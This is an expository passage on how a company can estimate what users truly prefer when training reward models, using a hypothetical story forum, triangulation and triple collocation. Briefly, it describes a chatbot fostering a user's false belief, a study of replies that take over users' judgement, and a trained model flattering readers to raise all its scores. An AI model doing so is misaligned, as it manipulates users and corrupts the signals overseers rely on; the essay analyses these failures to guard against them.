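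Ratings that reward such shaping do not necessarily make a model do more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations to tempt Claude into taking over users' judgements, and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies neither raised nor lowered the rate of troubling ones by much. The added criteria of honesty and harmlessness, which users' raw thumbs-up ratings lack, may have stopped the preference model from favouring troubling replies, but did not make it select against them.

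### Respectable tastes

People asked to reflect may endorse what they think they ought to endorse. The word "ideally" in Khambatta and colleagues' question seems to encourage respectable answers, and few people would like to say that they ideally want to read about a paternity scandal. Respondents' tendency to present themselves well could therefore bias answers about ideals more than answers about enjoyment.

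Some of this is ordinary measurement error. A reader may know that she would endorse an evening with a vampire romance and still tick the box for literary fiction. In that case the error is in the questionnaire rather than in R. The company can attach a consequence to the answer by letting readers set next month's recommendations in advance. Quickflix customers who put a documentary on their list were committing one of the three DVD slots they had at home, and participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment gave up money to keep limits on their own phones. Both choices are better evidence of what people endorse than a slider rating.

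A harder case is the reader who sincerely tells a survey, after long thought, that she should read more serious books, but believes this because her family always looked down on romances. Frankfurt's idea can be extended to her, since she can also ask whether she approves of caring so much about being respectable, and she may decide that she doesn't. But she could go on asking such questions forever, and a critic can argue that there is no more reason to treat her third desire as what she really wants than her first.

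The definition doesn't require people to prefer highbrow work on reflection, though. A nurse who reads eight instalments after a twelve-hour shift may fully approve of it when she thinks about it the next morning, because she needed to unwind. If a questionnaire about considered preferences never produces an answer like hers, the company should suspect that the questionnaire is flawed.

### How much time, and which facts?

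To estimate R, the forum has to decide when to ask people and what to tell them first. Suppose it randomly divides the readers of a new serial into three groups and asks whether they approve of how they spent the evening. In the first group, asked immediately, 70 per cent say yes, compared with 55 per cent in the second group, asked the next morning. The third group is also asked the next morning, but sees a record of how long they read before answering, and 40 per cent say yes.

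The third group had the most time and information, but its answer may not be the closest to R, because the company can't include every fact and whatever it selects will influence the answer. For example, "six instalments" and "three hours and ten minutes" can describe the same evening, but the second sounds much more like a waste of time. The company could just as truthfully remind the reader that they had laughed aloud twice.

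Waiting longer to ask a reader for her judgment can distort it too. By the next morning she knows how tired she is, and after six months she may know whether she still thinks about the serial, but by then she will have forgotten much of what it was like to read. She can therefore give the pleasure too little weight if asked late, as well as too much if asked early.

The forum can vary the wording, the facts and the delay, and see whether the answers settle. If approval stays near 40 per cent however the forum describes the evening and however much more it tells people, that is some evidence about R. If approval swings between 30 and 70 per cent, either the questions are poor or these readers have no settled view. In either case, the company should not pick the version of the question that gives it the best result and call the answer what readers really want.

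The definition can still be useful when no questionnaire can measure reflective endorsement. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him gives it a thumbs-up and will still approve next week. His approval rests on a false belief, so it isn't reflective endorsement, and an evaluator can establish this by checking whether the neighbours are spying on him.

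## Can several imperfect measures replace a perfect one?

Nobody can check how much a reader likes a story the way they can check a fact. The forum's votes, return visits, survey answers and editors' ratings are all faulty measures of it. If their faults have different causes, the company may still learn more from the four together than from the best one alone. Social scientists call this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating a distant point by sighting it from several places.

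### Agreement between unlike methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as regions on one scale. Agreement between two methods is evidence of reliability when the methods are nearly identical, and of validity when they are very different. If the forum's survey answers match what readers do unprompted, the survey is probably measuring something real.

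But a measure can also correlate with things it should have little to do with. Campbell and Fiske mention a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voice quality. The raters had probably formed a good general impression of some teachers and rated them higher on everything.

To detect this, researchers have to measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. Suppose the forum wants to measure how enjoyable its stories are and how easy they are to read. It asks about both in a survey and looks for signs of both in its logs. Readers who open the author's other stories probably enjoyed this one, and readers who rarely scroll back probably found it easy. The correlations across stories might be:

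| Pair of measures | What they have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment in the survey and in the logs | Construct | 0.40 |
| Ease in the survey and in the logs | Construct | 0.35 |
| Enjoyment and ease, both in the survey | Method | 0.60 |
| Enjoyment and ease, both in the logs | Method | 0.20 |
| Enjoyment in the survey, ease in the logs | Neither | 0.12 |
| Ease in the survey, enjoyment in the logs | Neither | 0.15 |

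The two measures of enjoyment should clearly correlate, and they do, at 0.40. This correlation should also be higher than those between measures that differ in both construct and method, and 0.40 is well above 0.12 and 0.15. Campbell and Fiske also want it to be higher than the correlation between answers to the same survey about different things. The forum's survey fails this test, because 0.40 is less than 0.60. Readers who liked a story seem to rate it generously on every question. If the forum measured three or more constructs, it could also check whether the constructs correlate in the same pattern in the survey as in the logs.

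Many real measures fail in the same way. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske reviewed a series of such studies, without seeking out bad ones, and found that the method usually affected the scores more than the trait did. Some of the agreement that Bakhshi and colleagues found between Meta's survey questions may also come from the shared survey method.

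Psychologists still use the framework, though they disagree about the statistics. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the statistical model that follows the framework most closely often fails to produce a usable answer, even on data simulated to fit the model. They return to the original comparisons, correct the correlations for measurement error and add significance tests. They also argue that a difference between methods can be worth studying in itself. On the forum, this may be true of the difference between what readers say and what they do.

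### Accuracy from three correlations

These comparisons show whether measures agree, but not how accurate each one is. With three measures of the same thing, the company can also estimate each one's accuracy if it makes some strong assumptions. Nutrition researchers call this the method of triads, and earth scientists call it triple collocation. *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) applied it to ocean wind estimates from buoys, satellites and a forecasting model, without treating any of the three as the truth.

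The forum needs all three figures for the same items, and a story has no return figure of its own. So suppose the company gives each of several hundred serials to a separate random group of readers. For each serial, it records the upvotes per reader, the average survey answer and the share of the group who come back the next month. It then expresses every figure as a distance from the average, in standard deviations:

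votes = a₁C + e₁

survey = a₂C + e₂

retention = a₃C + e₃

C is how much readers like the serial, on the same kind of scale. Each a is a measure's accuracy, meaning its correlation with C. Each e is that measure's total error, both recurring and random. A bias that adds the same amount to every serial's score drops out, because it doesn't affect a correlation.

If the errors are unrelated to C and to each other, the correlation between two measures is simply the product of their accuracies:

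r(votes, survey) = a₁a₂

r(votes, retention) = a₁a₃

r(survey, retention) = a₂a₃

Multiplying the two correlations that involve votes and dividing by the third leaves only the accuracy of votes:

r(votes, survey) × r(votes, retention) / r(survey, retention) = a₁a₂ × a₁a₃ / a₂a₃ = a₁²

Suppose the three correlations are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.35, in the order listed above. The squared accuracy of votes is 0.42 × 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.36, so their accuracy is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the survey and 0.5 for retention, so the company can identify the survey as its best measure without observing C.

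The estimates need a lot of data. McColl and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of about 500 sets of three measurements, and had more than 30,000 for each of their satellite products. If the forum has 500 serials, a correlation of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

The company also has to use a fair sample of stories. If it ranks stories by predicted votes and by quality, a story with few predicted votes reaches the front page only when its quality score is high. Votes and quality can then be negatively correlated among front-page stories even if they are unrelated in the whole collection. Cunningham and colleagues warn that platforms can't easily infer how quality relates to engagement from the items their users have seen. Assigning serials at random avoids this problem.

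### When two measures share an error

The method depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose some serials end every instalment on a cliffhanger. Readers upvote in the excitement of the moment and come back to learn what happens, even if they don't much like the serial. Votes and retention are then too high for the same serials, and the correlation between them rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The true accuracies haven't changed, but the estimates have:

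| Measure | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Survey | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Retention | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A correlation of only about 0.29 between the errors in votes and retention is enough to make the best measure look like the worst.

The three correlations give three equations for three unknown accuracies, so a solution almost always exists. The shared error adds a fourth unknown but no equation, so the company could not detect it unless the solution included an impossible accuracy above 1. That would require a correlation between votes and retention of more than 0.83.

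Nutrition researchers face this problem when they ask people what they eat. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* compared a questionnaire about usual diet with interviews about the past 24 hours. Both rely on self-report, so they may share errors, and agreement between them can make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. For some nutrients, the study added blood levels as a third measure, whose errors probably have other causes. By this method, the questionnaire's accuracy was good for folate and vitamin B12 but low to moderate for fatty acids. Adding blood levels helps, but it can't remove errors that the questionnaire and the interviews share.

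McColl and colleagues checked their assumptions by using different satellite products alongside the buoys. If the assumptions held, the estimated accuracy of the buoys should have stayed the same. It changed slightly, but by more than sampling error could explain. They suspect small violations of the assumptions, or faulty corrections for the fact that a buoy measures the wind at one point while a satellite averages it over an area.

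The forum can do the same by replacing votes with the editors' ratings. Suppose these ratings have an accuracy of 0.4 and errors unrelated to those of the other measures. They then correlate 0.24 with votes, 0.28 with the survey and 0.20 with retention. The survey's squared accuracy is now 0.28 × 0.35 / 0.20 = 0.49, so its estimated accuracy is 0.7 instead of 0.54. The survey hasn't changed, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

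### A fourth measure

The editors' ratings also allow a more systematic check. Four measures can form two pairs in three different ways. If all the errors are independent, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same result each time, because every product contains all four accuracies. Here it should be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084, but the company finds:

r(votes, survey) × r(retention, editors) = 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.084

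r(votes, retention) × r(survey, editors) = 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.140

r(votes, editors) × r(survey, retention) = 0.24 × 0.35 = 0.084

The figure of 0.140 reveals a shared error. It could lie between votes and retention, or between the survey and the editors, and the company can't tell which from these figures. Either explanation fits all six correlations exactly:

| Measure | Accuracy if votes and retention share the error | Accuracy if the survey and editors share the error |
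|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Survey | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Retention | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Editors | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The explanation in the last column is plausible. Readers who answer a survey and editors who sit on a panel may both favour respectable stories over the ones people enjoy. If so, votes are the company's best measure, but if cliffhangers are to blame, the survey is best and votes come second.

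To choose between the explanations, the company needs other evidence. It could test one suspected error directly, for example by removing the cliffhangers for a random half of readers. Or it could repeat the check with a fifth measure, such as sales of printed copies, in place of retention. If the three products now match, the survey and the editors probably don't share an error, so votes and retention do.

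This works only if the errors in sales are independent of the errors in the other measures, which becomes less plausible with each measure added. *Reforming Triple Collocation*, an abstract that extends the technique to any number of measures, warns that the assumption of uncorrelated errors will almost certainly fail when there are many. The errors in sales may not be independent if, for example, someone buys a printed copy because a cliffhanger left her wanting to know the ending.

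With only 500 serials, chance could also explain much of the gap between 0.084 and 0.140. The company would probably want a few thousand before relying on a difference of that size.

### Tying value to one trusted signal

Independence fails badly when the measures are actions on the same item. In their study of Twitter notifications, Milli and colleagues tried one version of their model in which users' actions were related only through whether they valued the tweet. Almost all the estimated probabilities came out below zero, which is impossible. One reason is that a user has to open a tweet before replying to it, so the two actions are correlated whether or not the user values the tweet.

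Milli and colleagues therefore modelled the links between actions and tied value to one signal, the "See less often" button, which they call an anchor. As a simplified example, suppose the forum has a button marked "not for me". Nobody who values a story presses it, and 10 per cent of those who don't value it do. If 4 per cent of all readers press the button, 4/10, or 40 per cent, didn't value the story. If only 1 per cent of the readers who upvoted the story press the button, 10 per cent of them didn't value it. So an upvote raises the probability that a reader valued the story from 60 to 90 per cent.

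This calculation doesn't require people to upvote honestly, or the errors in upvotes to be independent of those in retention. But the company has to know the 10 per cent figure. Milli and colleagues estimated the equivalent figure for Twitter by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that none of the random notifications were valuable and that half of the chosen ones were. They call this a heuristic that gives a rough estimate and needs care, since an algorithm built to attract clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

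Different groups of readers also have to press the button at the same rate when they don't value a story. Suppose an author's followers feel disloyal pressing it, so only 5 per cent of those who don't value a story do so, rather than the 10 per cent the company assumes. If 2 per cent of all the followers press it, the company will estimate that 20 per cent of them didn't value the story, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

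An anchor does bring back a gold standard, but a much more limited one, because the company treats the button as correct by definition only when somebody presses it. A reader who doesn't press it may have loved the story or never noticed the button. It is far safer to assume that a rare complaint is sincere than to assume that every upvote is. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, call a reference with known errors an "alloyed gold standard".

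All the other estimates depend on what the anchor measures. If readers press "not for me" because they have read enough vampire stories that night, the model will learn to treat temporary boredom with vampires as lack of value. Milli and colleagues decided against using likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. A count of likes doesn't reveal these motives, so a company has to study why people press a button before using it as an anchor.

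An anchor can also produce agreement that looks like independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues combined experts' ratings and pairwise comparisons of Chinese paintings into what they call a fused expert ground truth. They used paintings on which the ratings agreed as anchors for the scale. Two statistical procedures then gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.994. But both procedures used the same experts, comparisons and anchors. Without the anchors, the average gap between the two sets of scores grew from 0.157 to 0.282 on the five-point scale. The close match shows that the choice of procedure mattered little once the anchors were in place. If the experts shared a prejudice, both sets of scores would contain it. Zhao and colleagues say that the anchors define a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one.

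### Is it liking that the measures share?

Even if the forum's measures pass every check, C may not be how much readers like a serial. In the formulas, C is whatever the measures have in common, and the company has merely called it liking.

Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61 per cent of the systematic variation in scores was common to all the tests. This common factor could have been real technical ability, but it could also have been motivation or practice at multiple-choice questions, which all the tests used. Campbell and Fiske call it "uninterpretable" until researchers add traits and methods that differ more.

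On the forum, the common factor might be fame. A famous serial gets votes because other people have voted for it, and good survey answers because readers' friends praise it. Readers come back because their book club is discussing it, and the editors may have heard of it too. All the products could match, and the company would have an excellent measure of fame instead of preference. Adding sales figures would make the measure look more convincing without fixing this, because fame can raise sales too.

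The company would do better to measure fame separately, by asking readers whether they had heard of the serial before the forum gave it to them. If votes and survey answers agree more with fame than with each other, fame is probably a large part of what they share. The company can also repeat the calculation among readers who hadn't heard of any of the serials. It can't rule out every other trait the measures might share, though. As Campbell and Fiske point out, researchers can only show that a measure differs from the traits they have tested.

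### Who decides the weights?

If liking is what the measures have in common and their errors are independent, the company can combine them into a score that is more accurate than any one of them. The best weight for each measure is proportional to a/(1 − a²), which favours the more accurate ones. With accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the combined score's accuracy is 0.81, compared with 0.7 for the survey alone. Equal weights give 0.79, so the exact weights make little difference.

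Weights matter more when two measures share an error. If cliffhangers raise the correlation between votes and retention to 0.50, the company will give votes the most weight and the survey the least. It will expect an accuracy of 0.85 and get 0.73, barely better than the survey alone. Equal weights would give 0.76. A company that doesn't trust its accuracy estimates may therefore be wise not to use them as weights.

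If the measures capture different things, choosing their weights is a value judgment. Suppose the new version of the forum's model raises readers' enjoyment by ten points and lowers the editors' ratings by ten. The two versions tie if the measures have equal weight, but the new one wins if enjoyment gets slightly more weight and loses if it gets slightly less. More data would make the estimates of both changes more precise, but it couldn't show how large a gain in enjoyment would make up for the drop in the editors' ratings.

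Platforms make such choices all the time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a ranking formula usually has a weighted sum of predicted actions at its core, often with hundreds of further terms. Many participants in their workshop had found that more engaging posts tend to be lower in quality, especially among political and health posts. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Two other platforms at the workshop also treated political and health content differently from other content. These companies had evidence that the most engaging political posts tended to be poor, but they still had to decide how much engagement to give up for better ones.

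A combined score can also hide the conflict. If two versions tie, a manager may think it doesn't matter which one she releases, even though readers prefer one and editors prefer the other.

### Keeping one measure out of training

The combined accuracy of 0.81 applies to serials that existed before the company trained its model on the combined score. After training, flattering stories might raise votes, survey answers and return visits together. The measures would then agree because the model had learned to score well on all of them.

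Weather researchers have a strict rule against counting a combination of measures as another measure. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) estimates the errors in three sources of wind data, including weather balloons and winds derived from satellite images. It leaves out ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, because ERA5 already incorporates both of those sources. If ERA5 were included, its estimated error would shrink towards zero. Likewise, if the company trained the forum's reward model on votes and survey answers, the model's predictions don't count as another measure, however well they agree with both.

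Campbell and Fiske met a milder form of this in ratings of trainee psychologists. Staff rated the trainees after seeing how the trainees had rated themselves and their teammates. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammate ratings and self-ratings correlated at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske thought the earlier ratings had probably influenced the staff only a little, since the staff had so much other evidence. They still based their conclusions mainly on the teammate ratings and self-ratings, which were made separately.

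The company therefore has to keep at least one measure out of training, which makes the combined measure less accurate. If the errors are independent, accuracy is 0.81 with votes, retention and the survey together, 0.69 without the survey, and 0.78 without retention, so leaving out retention seems better. But if cliffhangers raise both votes and return visits, retention will rise along with votes and won't reveal the fault. Leaving out the survey reduces accuracy more, but the survey is more likely to show what training on votes has done. Even the editors' ratings, with an accuracy of only 0.4, could be a more useful check than retention if their errors are unrelated to cliffhangers.

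Asking new readers the same survey question doesn't make the survey a held-out measure. Using new readers guards against a model that has learned the quirks of the original respondents. But if the model has learned that flattery improves survey answers, it will flatter the new readers too. The company needs a different question or, better, a different kind of evidence. If it tests fifty versions and releases the one with the best survey result, part of that result will reflect luck or bias in that version's favour.

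A held-out measure will usually improve by less than the one the company trained on, even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the company picks existing serials whose votes are two standard deviations above average. Votes have an accuracy of 0.6, so readers like these serials 1.2 standard deviations more than average. The survey has an accuracy of 0.7, so it should put them 0.84 standard deviations above average if votes are noisy but still track liking. A result of 0.2 would suggest that votes no longer tracked liking. The expected figure is less certain for newly written serials, because the model may have found ways to win votes that no earlier writer used.

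### How thermometers improved without a perfect one

People who wanted to measure temperature once faced a similar problem. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they could already trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how they escaped this circle.

Temperature measurement began with the sensation of hot and cold. People trusted the first instruments because the fluid in them generally rose in things that felt hotter. Later they used the instruments to correct the sensation. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bowl, the same water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The instrument gives one reading, and people came to trust that reading instead. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, because each standard starts from an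 earlier one and then helps to correct it.

Thermometers that used boiling water as a fixed point for their scale helped to show that its temperature varies, partly with the vessel. In the 1770s, a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. He could prefer air to mercury without knowing the true temperature, since thermometers that give different readings at the same temperature can't all be right.

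The forum can improve its measures in much the same way. It can start with votes and require any new survey to agree with them in clear cases, such as a complete story compared with the same story missing its last page. Where the two disagree, it can check for a known weakness in votes, such as a lucky early upvote, and trust the survey if it finds one. It can also follow Regnault and compare two wordings of the same question. If the two wordings produce different rankings of the serials, at least one isn't measuring what the company intended.

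But better thermometers came to agree because they all measured one quantity. If preference is several things, better measures of it may not converge. Suppose votes measure what readers enjoy in the moment, and a survey the next day measures what they approve of. Removing the errors from both might raise their correlation only to 0.7. A company that believed in a single preference would treat the remaining gap as error, and might adjust the survey until it matched the votes, losing its only measure of approval.

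Campbell and Fiske suggest that when two methods disagree, both may be poor, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. In the last case, researchers may need to revise the concept and keep both tests.

Scientists who studied heat also had to learn to treat heat and temperature as separate quantities. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs heat while its temperature stays the same. Even a perfectly accurate thermometer in the ice can't register that heat.
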